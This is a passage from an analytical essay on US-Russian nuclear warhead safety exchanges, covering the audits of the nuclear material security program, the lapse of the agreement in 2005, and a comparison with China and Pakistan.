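The host may worry that a machine built by the inspecting country conceals a recorder or transmitter, while the inspector may worry that one built by the host has a hidden switch that turns the light green for any object. Bukharin assumed that the host would supply the equipment, or at least have unrestricted access to it before use. That favors secrecy, and it is hard to imagine a host accepting anything else.

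The designers tried to make the machine simple enough for both sides to examine. They proposed basic single-board computers, software that specialists could read line by line, and single-function displays. Before an inspection, the two sides could test the machine on unclassified radioactive samples. Between inspections, they could lock it away with two keys, one held by each country.

Bukharin thought such checks would probably be adequate, but this seems optimistic against a determined cheat. Reading the software does not show what is hidden in a chip, and a machine could give correct results for test samples and a false one for the object being inspected. The inspector can't check the result against the raw data from a pit, because the machine's purpose is to hide those data. The two governments never had to decide how much assurance was enough. As Paul White of Los Alamos told the roundtable,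 they have never put the monitoring techniques from this work to practical use.

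## What did the exchanges achieve, and why did they end?

Neither government used the dismantlement-monitoring equipment, but Russia, at least, used other results of the exchanges. In an article, Hecker and Paul White count more than 100 joint projects completed under the warhead exchange agreement. The agreement expired in 2005 without a successor, while a much larger American program to secure Russian nuclear material continued until 2014.

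### Workshops, contracts and what Russia kept

The figure of 100 projects roughly fits the participants' memories. In Hecker's roundtable, Rodion Voznyuk put VNIITF's share at close to 50, and Vladimir Rogachev recalled "a few tens" of contracts at VNIIEF. VNIIA and Sandia signed their first eight contracts in February 1995, almost four months before the agreement entered into force. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA considered his institute's early proposals part of the older lab-to-lab work, so any total depends on whether such work is counted.

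White recalled one workshop and more than seven other symposia in the first five years. The workshop in Sarov in June 2000 covered dismantlement safety, seven and a half years after Ilkaev had asked to discuss it. A Russian engineer told the audience that nuclear weapons "stink when taken apart" because the materials inside react with each other over the years. According to Hecker, people on both sides nodded. The Americans also gave their advice on dissolving explosive with DMSO at this meeting.

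The specialists also discussed wildfires, a danger both laboratories later faced. In May 2000, a fire at Los Alamos burned more than 400 homes and 30 percent of the laboratory's land, and threatened buildings that held explosives, plutonium and tritium. The laboratories held seminars on protecting nuclear sites from fire, and the fire departments of Los Alamos and Sarov joined the exchange visits. Sarov fought a peat fire at the edge of its nuclear complex in 2010, and Los Alamos had another serious wildfire in 2011. Hecker writes that the discussions benefited both countries, but gives no example of what either fire department did differently as a result.

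After the attacks of September 2001, much of the work turned to terrorism. This work was useful, but little of it concerned warheads. In the National Research Council's *Scientific and Technical Cooperation* (2005), a joint committee of the American and Russian academies of sciences listed the topics, which included detecting radiation and explosives, building containers that withstand a blast, and limiting the harm from a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosive. Afanasiev describes some of VNIIEF's contracts in this area. The institute calculated for Sandia how a dirty bomb would contaminate a big city. For Los Alamos, it developed ways to clean concrete, marble and granite, and between 2002 and 2008 it built a prototype mobile unit that removes radioactive and toxic pollution from the air.

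The best evidence that Russia valued the results is that its institutions made use of them. After the TOBOS trials, the Ministry of Defense worked on introducing some of the monitoring technology at its own sites. Hecker also cites a Russian safety expert who credited the exchanges with new federal rules in Russia on keeping warheads safe and responding to accidents. Neither account gives the number of sites that got the equipment or identifies the rules that changed. Still, these steps are stronger evidence than the participants' praise for one another, because a defense ministry is unlikely to install equipment just to be polite.

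### Did the exchanges prevent an accident?

Nobody measured how many accidents the exchanges prevented, and it is hard to see how anyone could have. Hecker's case for the exchanges in *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of *Doomed to Cooperate*, is that nearly 25 years after the Soviet collapse, there had been no disaster in the Russian nuclear complex, no serious nuclear accident and no stolen warhead. He adds that only a little nuclear material had gone missing and few experts had taken their knowledge abroad.

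The absence of serious warhead accidents is weaker evidence for the exchanges than it looks, because such accidents are rare anyway. Suppose the exchanges cut the chance of one in Russia from 1 percent a year to half a percent (both figures are invented). The chance of ten years without an accident would then be about 95 percent with the exchanges (0.995 to the power of 10) and 90 percent without them (0.99 to the power of 10), so an accident-free decade would have been likely either way. If an accident had seemed very likely beforehand, its absence would be stronger evidence, but it could also mean that the fear was exaggerated.

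Another problem is that the exchange came late. *Nuclear Weapons in Russia*, a briefing for Congress (Woolf 2003), reports that the last long-range warheads had followed the tactical ones back to Russia by the end of 1996. Russian officials claimed to be dismantling about 2,000 warheads a year, but the United States could not confirm this. If Russia kept up that rate from the middle of 1992, it had taken apart some 16,000 warheads before the specialists met in Sarov to discuss how to do it safely. Russian crews must have done most of the dangerous work without advice from the exchange, although American blankets and containers helped with transport and storage.

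Security may also have been better than outsiders feared. General Eugene Habiger, who commanded American strategic nuclear forces, visited Russian warhead storage sites in October 1997 and June 1998. He found fewer technical devices and more guards than at American bases, but had no serious concerns. He saw only sites for strategic weapons, so his visits gave no evidence about the storage of tactical weapons, which worried Congress more.

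Outsiders also had no reliable way to learn of a loss or a small accident at a closed site. In September 1997, Alexander Lebed, a former head of Russia's Security Council, alleged that the authorities could not find 100 of 250 portable nuclear munitions. By early October he seemed to have withdrawn the allegation, and other Russians argued over whether such munitions had ever existed. The White House said it had no credible information that any Russian weapon had reached the black market.

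The exchanges probably made some operations safer, since specialists received advice they had asked for and could test for themselves. But nobody can say by how much, and most accounts of the benefits come from people who did the work.

### The larger program to secure nuclear material

The evidence is better about the effort to protect highly enriched uranium and plutonium, because Congress sent auditors. That effort also began with lab-to-lab projects. In 1995, the Department of Energy established the Material Protection, Control and Accounting program, which paid for fences, vault doors, cameras, alarms and computerized inventories at Russian sites. American funding rose from about $41 million in 1995 to $99 million in 1996, according to figures cited in *The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation* (Talmadge, 2005).

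By February 2001, the department had identified 252 buildings at 40 sites that needed better security. These buildings held 603 metric tons of material, enough for almost 40,000 bombs. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) reported that 81 buildings had complete new systems and another 34 had basic improvements such as stronger doors and bricked-up windows. These 115 buildings held about 32 percent of the material. The department had spent $557.9 million by the end of September 2000.

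| Type of site | Buildings needing security | Open to American teams | Closed to American teams | With complete or basic new systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 89 | 78 | 11 | 59 |
| Naval fuel | 36 | 36 | 0 | 24 |
| Weapons laboratories and plants | 127 | 34 | 93 | 32 |
| Total | 252 | 148 | 104 | 115 |

The Russian navy let American teams into every building on the list, while Minatom kept them out of nearly three-quarters of the buildings in the weapons complex. The number of buildings in the complex with at least basic improvements was close to the number the Americans could enter, so lack of access seems to have limited the work there more than lack of money did.

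The Americans wanted to enter buildings to find out what material they held, design a suitable system, and check that the site installed and used it properly. Minatom objected, citing national security and the Russian law on state secrets. Some sites showed the visitors only the perimeter. In September 1999, the Department of Energy suspended new work at Sarov, Snezhinsk and the four plants that assembled and dismantled warheads.

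Four months later, the department offered to accept other kinds of proof. A site could supply photographs and videotapes from before and after the work, admit a single member of the American team, or have its director certify the result in writing. The department tried this approach with Sarov and Snezhinsk, but a year later it still had no agreement on their sensitive buildings. At Sarov, the Americans had already given Russian staff equipment to install in buildings the Americans could not enter. The department's reviewers judged the risk of theft there was still high.

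The warhead exchange mostly avoided this problem because a specialist can lecture on fire safety without inspecting the listener's building, whereas a government that pays for an alarm system wants to see that it was installed.

Where the Americans did have access, the results were good but uneven. The reviewers examined projects at 30 sites and found that the new systems were reducing the risk of theft at 22. At six sites the work had so far achieved little or nothing, and at two it was too early to tell. GAO's auditors visited nine sites and saw problems at three. One had left the gate to its central storage facility open and unattended so that employees would not have to use the combination locks. At another, the auditors set off the metal detectors and the guards did not respond. The third had received heavy containers that could be bolted to the floor, but some were empty while material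 remained in the old ones.

These assessments described conditions only at the time they were made. Livermore had designed a way to track 30 elements of a site's security over time, but the department decided it was too complicated and time-consuming. As a result, the program had no regular measure of whether its equipment still worked, even though it had cost more than half a billion dollars.

Access remained a problem. In March 2003, GAO's *Additional Russian Cooperation Needed to Facilitate U.S. Efforts to Improve Security* found that most of the department's spending over the previous two years had not gone to securing buildings, but to work such as maintaining earlier equipment and drafting regulations. Four years later, the department's nuclear security agency gave a more positive account, putting total spending in Russia at about $1.6 billion and saying it had improved security at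 roughly 75 percent of the sites of concern (NNSA, 2007). These included all 50 of the navy's nuclear sites, 11 Strategic Rocket Forces sites and more than 175 buildings in the nuclear complex.

The same year, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) warned that the department's count of secured buildings might be misleading. GAO put spending at about $1.3 billion for material sites in Russia and other countries, whereas NNSA's figure covers both material and warhead sites, but only in Russia. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) noted that Russia had kept major facilities in three closed cities out of the program altogether.

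### Did America pay for its rival's weapons?

Some Americans later asked whether it would have been wiser to leave Russia to deal with its crumbling nuclear complex alone. Part of the worry is that if Washington pays for something Moscow would have built anyway, such as a fence, Moscow can spend the savings on missiles.

The evidence suggests that Russia would not have built many of the fences around its nuclear material without American help, since sites that couldn't afford to run alarms are unlikely to have bought them. Woolf relayed reports that some facilities disconnected their alarms to save on electricity bills and reduce false alarms. At six of the nine sites GAO visited in its 2001 audit, Russian officials said it would be difficult to run the new systems without American help.

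The objection is stronger for warheads, since Russia would have had to guard and dismantle them even without help. The exchange also helped keep Russian weapons scientists employed and competent, which Clinton's 1996 directive made an explicit aim. Hecker acknowledges in *Epilogue* that Russia later relied more on nuclear weapons and adopted a more aggressive doctrine. He argues that the greater danger in the 1990s was that weapons, material or expertise would leak out of an impoverished nuclear complex. That seems right, and the contracts were small next to the cost of a missile program. But the United States did help preserve skills that Russia could also use to design new weapons.

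Spying was a concern in both countries. Every visit gave the guests a chance to learn more than the hosts intended, and American demands to enter sensitive buildings must have looked like reconnaissance to some Russian officers. Roger Hagengruber of Sandia said that "nuclear tourism" and perceived exploitation encouraged Russia's FSB to become "hard-nosed". Hecker maintains that the cooperation compromised neither side's national security information. He could judge what the scientists said to each other well, but he would not have heard about a successful intelligence operation. The Americans also learned some things by design, since one of the directive's goals was greater transparency about the Russian stockpile.

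The complaints about waste are the best documented. In 1995, the Department of Energy expected to finish installing security systems for nuclear material by 2002 for $400 million. By 2001, it expected to spend $2.2 billion through 2020, though on a wider range of work. The academies' committee reported that American scientists found their assignments in the nonproliferation programs "numbingly bureaucratic" and left as soon as they could. It also reported that Russian scientists had little say in defining the projects. Hagengruber complained that companies and former officials used the work for personal gain.

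Hagengruber thought everything had gone well until Washington became too involved. His job as a laboratory vice president may have shaped that view, but Talmadge, who interviewed officials as well as scientists, came to a similar conclusion about the material program. Cooperation worked best when officials set the goals and found the money while scientists planned and ran the projects, and it stagnated from the late 1990s as bureaucratic control grew in both countries. Most of these complaints were about how the governments ran the larger programs, so they are not good reasons to think that exchanging safety advice was a mistake.

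### The 2000 renewal and the drift away from safety

In the preamble to the 1994 agreement, the U.S. and Russian governments said they wanted to make the handling of warheads safer "through the exchange of accumulated experience". By 2000, the work had spread well beyond that, and the renewal allowed it to broaden further. Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF remembered that, besides the ambiguous sentence on dismantlement, the renewal had new wording that allowed scientific and technical cooperation in general.

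More money arrived at about the same time. Richard Smith of Sandia said much of it was not for what he and his colleagues considered the real exchange, and that the focus moved toward arms control. This shift brought in other American laboratories, such as Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, and Russian institutes that did not design weapons. The projects produced some good science. Vorontsova said they paid for costly experiments on identifying nuclear material without opening its container, but also that the program's boundaries became less clear.

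White, who had helped to start the exchange, thought it had become entangled with other programs. The United States was paying for a large storage facility for Russian nuclear material under Nunn–Lugar and wanted assurance about what went into it. The laboratories began using the warhead exchange to study how to provide that assurance. White thought they may have had the best intentions, but that the work came closer to sensitive matters and drew attention from safety. Vorontsova also saw contract proposals that resembled the Nuclear Cities Initiative, an American program to create civilian jobs in the closed cities. She said the shift toward commerce and job creation worried Rosatom and contributed to the decision not to renew.

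Several of the Americans who complained about the drift worked at Sandia, which had to share the program with other laboratories, so they had a reason to dislike the change. Robert Huelskamp of Sandia said that the Energy Department's nonproliferation funds went to the Russian laboratories but not to the American ones. But Vorontsova and Voznyuk, who had no such grievance, described the same drift. Huelskamp's claim that the link with the two defense ministries began to break in 2000 is harder to accept, because both countries' military agencies took part in TOBOS after that.

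### Why did nobody renew it in 2005?

The dispute over liability fits the timing best. The two governments disagreed about how much legal protection American agencies and contractors should have when they worked on nuclear projects in Russia, for example if an American device started a fire in a Russian storage building and someone had to pay for the damage. Jerry Freedman, who handled the cooperation at the Department of Energy, said that both funding and the range of permitted topics were shrinking by October 2002, the start of fiscal year 2003. Worries about liability had made contracts harder to approve on both sides, and Russia wanted a more formal agreement than the Moscow Protocol.

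In late July 2003, the United States announced it would not renew its agreements with Russia on plutonium disposal and the Nuclear Cities Initiative, because the two sides could not agree on liability. Voznyuk recalled that in the same year "the politicians" told his side not to sign new contracts under the warhead exchange. In 2005, the National Academies called liability one of the most persistent obstacles to cooperation on nonproliferation, and the joint committee urged both countries to join an international convention on compensation for nuclear damage.

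Russian security officials also became stricter. Hecker and White write that Moscow increasingly resisted American technical staff at its nuclear facilities, and Vorontsova agreed that tighter security played a role "to some extent". The academies' committee noted that Russians particularly resented the lack of equal access to American sites. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Russia kept cooperating on nuclear material, which required far more intrusive visits. In February 2005, four months before the warhead agreement expired, Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin promised to continue security upgrades at nuclear facilities "through and beyond 2008" (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 2005).

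Money caused strain in both countries. According to Vorontsova, the agreement was meant from the beginning to include a Russian financial contribution, but Russia could not afford one in the 1990s. She said that the inequality hung over the relationship "like the sword of Damocles", although VNIIEF paid for some projects itself. Freedman could often find money for the Russian specialists but struggled to pay the American ones. By the early 2000s, VNIIA was better off and more interested in scientific problems than in contracts, according to its former director, Yuri Barmakov. Unequal funding probably made the exchange less popular, but funding had been just as unequal in 2000, when both governments renewed the agreement.

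Vorontsova also said that the program had "exhausted itself", judged by the objectives of the 1990s. The emergency of those years had passed, but warheads continue to age, and the people who designed and tested them retire. German Smirnov of VNIIA remembered specialists in both countries trying to extend the agreement and add more working groups, which suggests they did not think the work was finished.

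The drift and the liability dispute probably combined to end the exchange. Article 7 of the 1994 agreement protected technical advice from damage claims, but not contracts or hardware, and by 2003 the exchange consisted largely of contracts. The program for nuclear material also used many contracts, but it had the umbrella agreement for Nunn–Lugar aid, which American officials considered important for protecting their staff legally. It also had a much larger budget and both presidents' public support. The warhead exchange had none of these advantages, and after 2000 it no longer had a simple purpose that its supporters could defend.

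### When did it end?

Participants give different dates for the end of the exchanges because they count different events as the end. A laboratory official might give the date when new contracts stopped, while a lawyer might give the date when the agreement expired. Work also continued for years under contracts the laboratories had already signed.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2002 | Funding and permitted topics are already shrinking |
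| 2003 | VNIITF receives instructions to sign no new contracts |
| June 2005 | The agreement expires |
| 2006 | Sandia has no new projects; the United States proposes separate documents on liability and intellectual property |
| 2008 | Russia proposes to drop the wider wording and negotiate a separate agreement on research |
| 2009 | Sandia finishes closing down its projects |

The American proposals of 2006 show that officials still hoped to revive the agreement a year after it expired. Vorontsova recalled that the legal discussions took a long time and never produced a basis for new contracts. In the Russian proposal of 2008, a letter to the head of NNSA, Rosatom head Sergei Kiriyenko suggested a new agreement on basic and applied research, so by then Russia no longer wanted to pursue science through an agreement about warheads. (The roundtable calls Kiriyenko prime minister, a post he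 had held in 1998.)

The dispute over intellectual property looks more like a symptom of the exchanges' breakdown than a cause. The 1994 agreement already had an annex on intellectual property, and according to participants, the American side proposed a new document after the agreement had expired.

### Nuclear cooperation after 2005

American spending on the wider effort was still growing when the warhead agreement lapsed. Woolf (2005), in *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, put the annual cost of all such programs at just over $1 billion, up from the original $400 million. But Russia needed the money less each year. In December 2010, GAO described high-level Russian commitment to nuclear security cooperation as "questionable".

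In October 2012, Russia refused to renew the Nunn–Lugar umbrella agreement. According to The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Sign New Anti-Proliferation Deal*, Moscow considered the program outdated and said it no longer needed financial help. An American spokesman said the Kremlin had also objected to a "very aggressive and intrusive" approach to securing nuclear material. On 14 June 2013, three days before the old agreement expired, the two countries signed a narrower one. The White House's *United States and the Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013) presented it as building on the program's success. Work on nuclear material could continue, but according to an American government text published in Scoop's *New Legal Framework for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, Russia took over "full responsibility" for protecting its warheads.

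That September in Vienna, the two governments also signed an agreement on nuclear research. The Moscow Times' *US, Russia Expand Civilian Nuclear Pact* reported that it covered subjects including reactor design, nuclear medicine and radioactive waste. The agreement was close to what Kiriyenko had proposed in 2008, but the scientists had little chance to use it.

After the crisis in Ukraine began in February 2014, both governments refused to authorize meetings between their weapons scientists. Hecker describes a stalemate in which Washington was willing to keep working on security but not on science and nuclear energy, while Moscow welcomed work in those two areas but no longer wanted help with the security of its own complex. In December 2014, Russia ended nearly all of the remaining security cooperation in response to American sanctions. Since fiscal year 2015, American law has largely barred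 NNSA from paying for new work in Russia unless the energy secretary grants a waiver.

The Americans also lost most of their knowledge of how well Russia protects its nuclear material. In 2020, GAO's experts thought that Russian sites had probably kept up their defenses against outsiders but were unlikely to be guarding adequately against their own staff. They also doubted that Russian funding had made up for the lost American money. The Russian government refused GAO's request for interviews, and GAO's study did not cover warhead security.

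People outside government kept making proposals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, announced in *Joint report highlights need and opportunities for U.S. and Russian cooperation* that 55 experts from the two countries had drawn up a list of more than 50 possible projects. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020) reported that GAO expected any future partnership to be much more modest than the old aid programs and to consist mainly of training and sharing information. The warhead exchange had started in much the same way.

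Relations worsened further, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reported that Washington had declined a Russian offer to keep the limits and wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two countries were holding no dialogue.

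On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes and promised a dialogue on "reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called this useful but "woefully insufficient", noting that a similar dialogue among the three countries since 2010 had produced no tangible results on disarmament. In December 2026, there were still no negotiations on reducing weapons. The promised dialogue is broad enough to include warhead safety if any of the three governments wants to raise it.

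## Why did complex safety technology reach Russia but not China or Pakistan?

American officials also considered sharing warhead safety technology with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, with China in the 1980s and 1990s, and with Pakistan from 1998. They told the Soviet Union about a simple lock, gave Pakistan basic equipment and training, and refused to give China or Pakistan more advanced devices. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used archives and 20 interviews to compare these cases with Russia in the 1990s. He argues that a state's success in sharing weapons safety technology with a rival depends on how complex the technology is and how much contact the two countries' specialists have had. He has also applied this argument to AI.

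### What makes a safeguard hard to share

The earliest permissive action links were little more than combination locks that stopped anyone without the code from arming the weapon. An engineer who hears of the idea can design one for their own country's weapons without further help.

Later American warheads have safeguards inside the firing system itself. A strong link is a switch that keeps electrical power from the detonators until it receives a particular pattern of signals, which lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to fire and that fails at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weak link must fail before the strong link does, so that the weapon can no longer fire once the strong link fails. To ensure this order, engineers need to know where the parts sit, how heat travels through the warhead and how the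 detonators get their power, all of which governments guard closely.

Written instructions would not be enough, even if a government were willing to hand them over. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. For example, an engineer may remember from failed tests that a certain kind of switch sticks after years in storage, but mention it only when a colleague proposes using one.

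Sharing a complex safeguard therefore takes long conversations between people who know their own country's secrets. They have to judge what they can safely say in each answer, and officials at home have to trust that judgment. Ding argues that this trust comes from earlier joint work. American and Russian specialists had worked together since the nuclear tests of 1988. By the time they came to negative guidance on tamper protection and the TOBOS monitoring project, both governments had seen them follow the rules for years.

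Ding uses a two-by-two table with complexity on one axis and contact on the other. The version below applies his argument to the four cases and uses the advice on the solvent DMSO to fill the cell they leave empty.

| | Weak contact between specialists | Strong contact between specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Simple technology | Sharing can work: the Soviet Union in 1962–63; basic equipment for Pakistan | Sharing is easy: DMSO for Russia in 2000 |
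| Complex technology | Sharing fails: China in the 1990s; permissive action links for Pakistan | Sharing can work: monitoring systems and tamper protection for Russia |

### Telling Moscow about the locks, 1962–63

On 6 June 1962, President John F. Kennedy decided to buy locks for every nuclear weapon stationed with NATO commands in Europe, whether American or allied forces would use it. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), also covered weapons that the United States had not yet sent there. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan. He meant Moscow to hear about them, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been as disastrous for the United States as an ordered one.

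American and Soviet weapons designers had almost no contact at the time, but this disclosure did not require any. Soviet engineers needed to understand only that a weapon could stay locked until senior commanders released a code. They could work out the rest themselves without telling the Americans anything about Soviet weapons.

The case fits Ding's argument, but it is a weak comparison with Russia in the 1990s. Washington revealed that the locks existed and what they were for, which is much less help than years of joint engineering. It is also hard to tell how much the disclosure changed Soviet practice, because Moscow had its own reasons to keep its officers from firing nuclear weapons without orders.

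### China: requests, a narrow program and the Cox report

Chinese specialists asked for help with permissive action links well before the 1990s. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, in 1980 or 1982 (the paper gives both dates). His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home, and they asked for help with these locks. He passed the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

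The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a doubtful reason for withholding the technology from China. Its ban on helping other countries make nuclear weapons does not cover states that exploded a device before 1967, and China tested one in 1964. The treaty also forbids giving any country nuclear weapons or control over them, but advice on a lock transfers neither weapons nor control. American secrecy law was a stronger obstacle.

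By 1994 the case for helping China was strong. In a white paper for the Energy Department that May, Hecker and his Los Alamos colleagues concluded that China had designed its warheads mainly for reliability and relied on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads did not appear to be one-point safe or to contain insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. In October, Hecker and four colleagues visited China's main weapons laboratory in Mianyang, where their hosts showed particular interest in safety features inside the weapon. China exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur that same week without the visitors' knowledge.

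Hecker recommended nuclear weapons safety as one of four subjects to start with, but the State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and safeguards for nuclear material. Officials from six government bodies supervised it. According to Hecker, most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. The laboratories began workshops in 1996 and joint projects in 1997, and in June 1998 they demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. Hecker writes that Los Alamos meanwhile lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

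The ties with China had never gone as deep as those with Russia. They consisted mostly of visits and lectures, and a few people accounted for many of the trips. Danny Stillman, an intelligence specialist at Los Alamos, went to China nine times during the 1990s, six of them after he retired in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He visited weapons facilities and talked at length with Chinese designers. This must have taught the Americans a lot, but visits by an intelligence specialist were a poor way to build the kind of trust Ding describes. Access was also uneven. In 1994 the Energy Department turned down a Chinese request to see the Nevada Test Site in return for an American visit to Lop Nur in 1990.

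The program ended because of an investigation that was at first unrelated to it. In 1998 a House committee under Christopher Cox began to examine whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October it extended the inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese source had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W88, a modern American submarine warhead. The committee finished its classified report in January 1999 and concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. According to *The China Problem* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the committee also concluded that China had spied on the laboratories for decades and that the penetration "almost certainly continues today".

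Scholars at Stanford objected that some of the Cox report's facts were wrong and some of its conclusions unwarranted. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed with the report that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, which had probably sped up its work. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to assess the value of contacts between the laboratories, including for safety. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos until 1997 and had a stake in its reputation, writes that nobody has proved the accusations of spying there.

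China then broke off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Mianyang laboratory, told Hecker that he wanted to resume contact, but that a senior Chinese general required a letter stating that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear security agency NNSA, could get colleagues in the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The general had personal reasons to insist. Many people in China had believed the Cox report, and it had humiliated the scientists who saw the country's warheads as their own achievement.

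Cooperation with Chinese civilian institutes recovered, and the United States and China later opened a nuclear security training center near Beijing. By July 2026 official contact on nuclear security had stopped again, according to NTI (2026), though experts from both countries still met at the center.

### Pakistan: money and training, but no locks

American officials debated giving Pakistan permissive action links after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the September 2001 attacks. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis 2007) quotes the New York Times report that revealed these debates. Many nuclear experts in the government favored sharing the devices because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. State Department officials ruled that sharing them would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law. Others feared that it would teach Pakistan too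 much about American weapons. The newspaper reported that the same fear had kept the Clinton administration from sharing the technology with China.

The United States instead spent almost $100 million over six years on a secret program to help Pakistan secure its arsenal. CJR's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007) criticized the New York Times for withholding the story for so long. After the story was published, Pakistan's Foreign Office called it exaggerated. Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) carried the ministry's statement, which described the help as "rudimentary training", ideas for better security and surveillance, and basic equipment to stop smugglers from moving nuclear material through ports. The ministry had domestic reasons to play down American involvement, but its description agrees with the American account that the program excluded the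 most advanced devices.

Pakistan also set limits, and its Foreign Office said that "red lines" protected the country's control and safety procedures. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) noted a debate over whether this reluctance to reveal details had made the American help less effective. Guards can learn to use radiation detectors without describing the warheads they protect, but American engineers would have needed some knowledge of a warhead's firing system to fit a lock to it.

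### Hidden switches and readier weapons

According to the New York Times report, Pakistani officials suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn the weapons off. The suspicion was reasonable, because a permissive action link can block a weapon from firing, and the designers of its electronics could add a hidden way to block it permanently. Testing could not rule this out, just as it could not rule out a hidden switch in an information barrier.

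A country can avoid this danger by taking the idea and building the device itself, as the Soviet Union could in the 1960s. But building a complex safeguard independently requires the most tacit knowledge, and so the most conversation with foreign experts. Pakistan didn't trust American devices or the Americans themselves, so it had little reason to want either to accept a device or to discuss its warheads with them.

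Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies how governments control their nuclear weapons, worries that successful help may make a government deploy its warheads more readily, because it is confident they won't go off by accident or without orders. In a hypothetical case, if a lock halved the risk from each deployed weapon but led the government to deploy three times as many, the total risk would rise by half. Kennedy's 1962 order gives the worry some support, since the locks probably made it easier to keep sending nuclear weapons to allied forces.

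The objection hardly applies to Russia, which already had thousands of deployed warheads. It matters more for Pakistan, which outside analysts at the time generally believed stored its warheads apart from its missiles. A safe lock would have removed one reason for keeping them apart, whereas the training and detectors that Pakistan actually received did not make its warheads any readier to fire. But in a crisis, a government might deploy its weapons with or without good locks, and good locks would then be very useful.

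### Can four cases separate the explanations?

Of the four cases, only Russia received complex safety technology, so anything else unusual about Russia in the 1990s could also explain the result.

Russia's poverty may explain the difference. The Soviet collapse left the Russian laboratories needing money and made Washington fear for Russia's warheads. Hecker expected similar turmoil in the Chinese nuclear complex but did not find it. The collapse may have caused both the contact and the sharing, in which case contact by itself mattered less than Ding suggests. But money cannot explain everything. VNIIA and the Russian Defense Ministry took part in TOBOS even though VNIIA was by then better off and cared less about contracts. Pakistan accepted American money but still kept the Americans away from its warheads.

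American law explains less of this difference than officials implied. The Non-Proliferation Treaty classes both Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states, and the Atomic Energy Act barred sharing weapon secrets with either. The warhead exchange agreement with Russia stayed within the law, and Washington could have sought a similar one with China. Law was probably a more serious barrier with Pakistan, which the treaty classes as a non-nuclear-weapon state even though it has nuclear weapons.

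Domestic politics explains why the China program ended in 1999, but not why the State Department decided more than four years earlier to leave out warhead safety. It also does not explain the Pakistan case well, because that program was secret and most of the public could not have objected to it.

An explanation based on the risks and benefits to the United States is harder to dismiss. The benefits alone don't explain why Pakistan got no locks, since its arsenal worried American experts. The risk of teaching other countries about warhead design fits much better. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, but China had conducted only about 45. An American safeguard would have taught a Russian designer little about warheads, while a Chinese or Pakistani designer might have learned a good deal. This risk explains all four cases about as well as contact does,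 since the 1962 speech revealed hardly anything.

Separating the two explanations would require a less experienced country whose specialists had close contact with the Americans. France in the 1970s nearly fits, and it did receive negative guidance. But France was an ally, so Washington had less to fear from what French designers learned.

In China's case, weak contact between the scientists was partly a result of the decision not to share. Contact with Mianyang was growing in 1994, and scientists on both sides wanted more, but it dwindled because Washington would not let them discuss the subjects they cared about. Ding's argument can still hold, since a few years of visits and lectures are not the same as joint work, but contact looks less like an independent cause.

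Close contact does not guarantee that specialists will work on safety, either. Hecker's review of Russian publications found that Russian and Chinese weapons institutes have cooperated since the early 1990s, mostly on science relevant to weapons, with little mention of safety or security. But the published record may be misleading. The Los Alamos white paper suggested that Russia might already have helped China with permissive action links, which neither country would have publicized.

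The cases are also hard to compare because they involved different kinds of technology. China and Pakistan were interested in locks that act on a weapon's firing system. Most of the work with Russia stayed outside the warhead, including the complex monitoring system in TOBOS, which Russian engineers had designed. The negative guidance on tamper protection was closer to what China and Pakistan wanted, but it did not include American designs. Russia may have received more help partly because much of it was easier to give.

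Ding's explanation is most convincing about how the work with Russia was possible at all, since it is hard to imagine strangers giving each other negative guidance on tamper protection. The four cases do not show that more contact would have been enough for China or Pakistan to get the same help, because American officials would still have worried about what those countries might learn.

### When leaders are willing to cooperate

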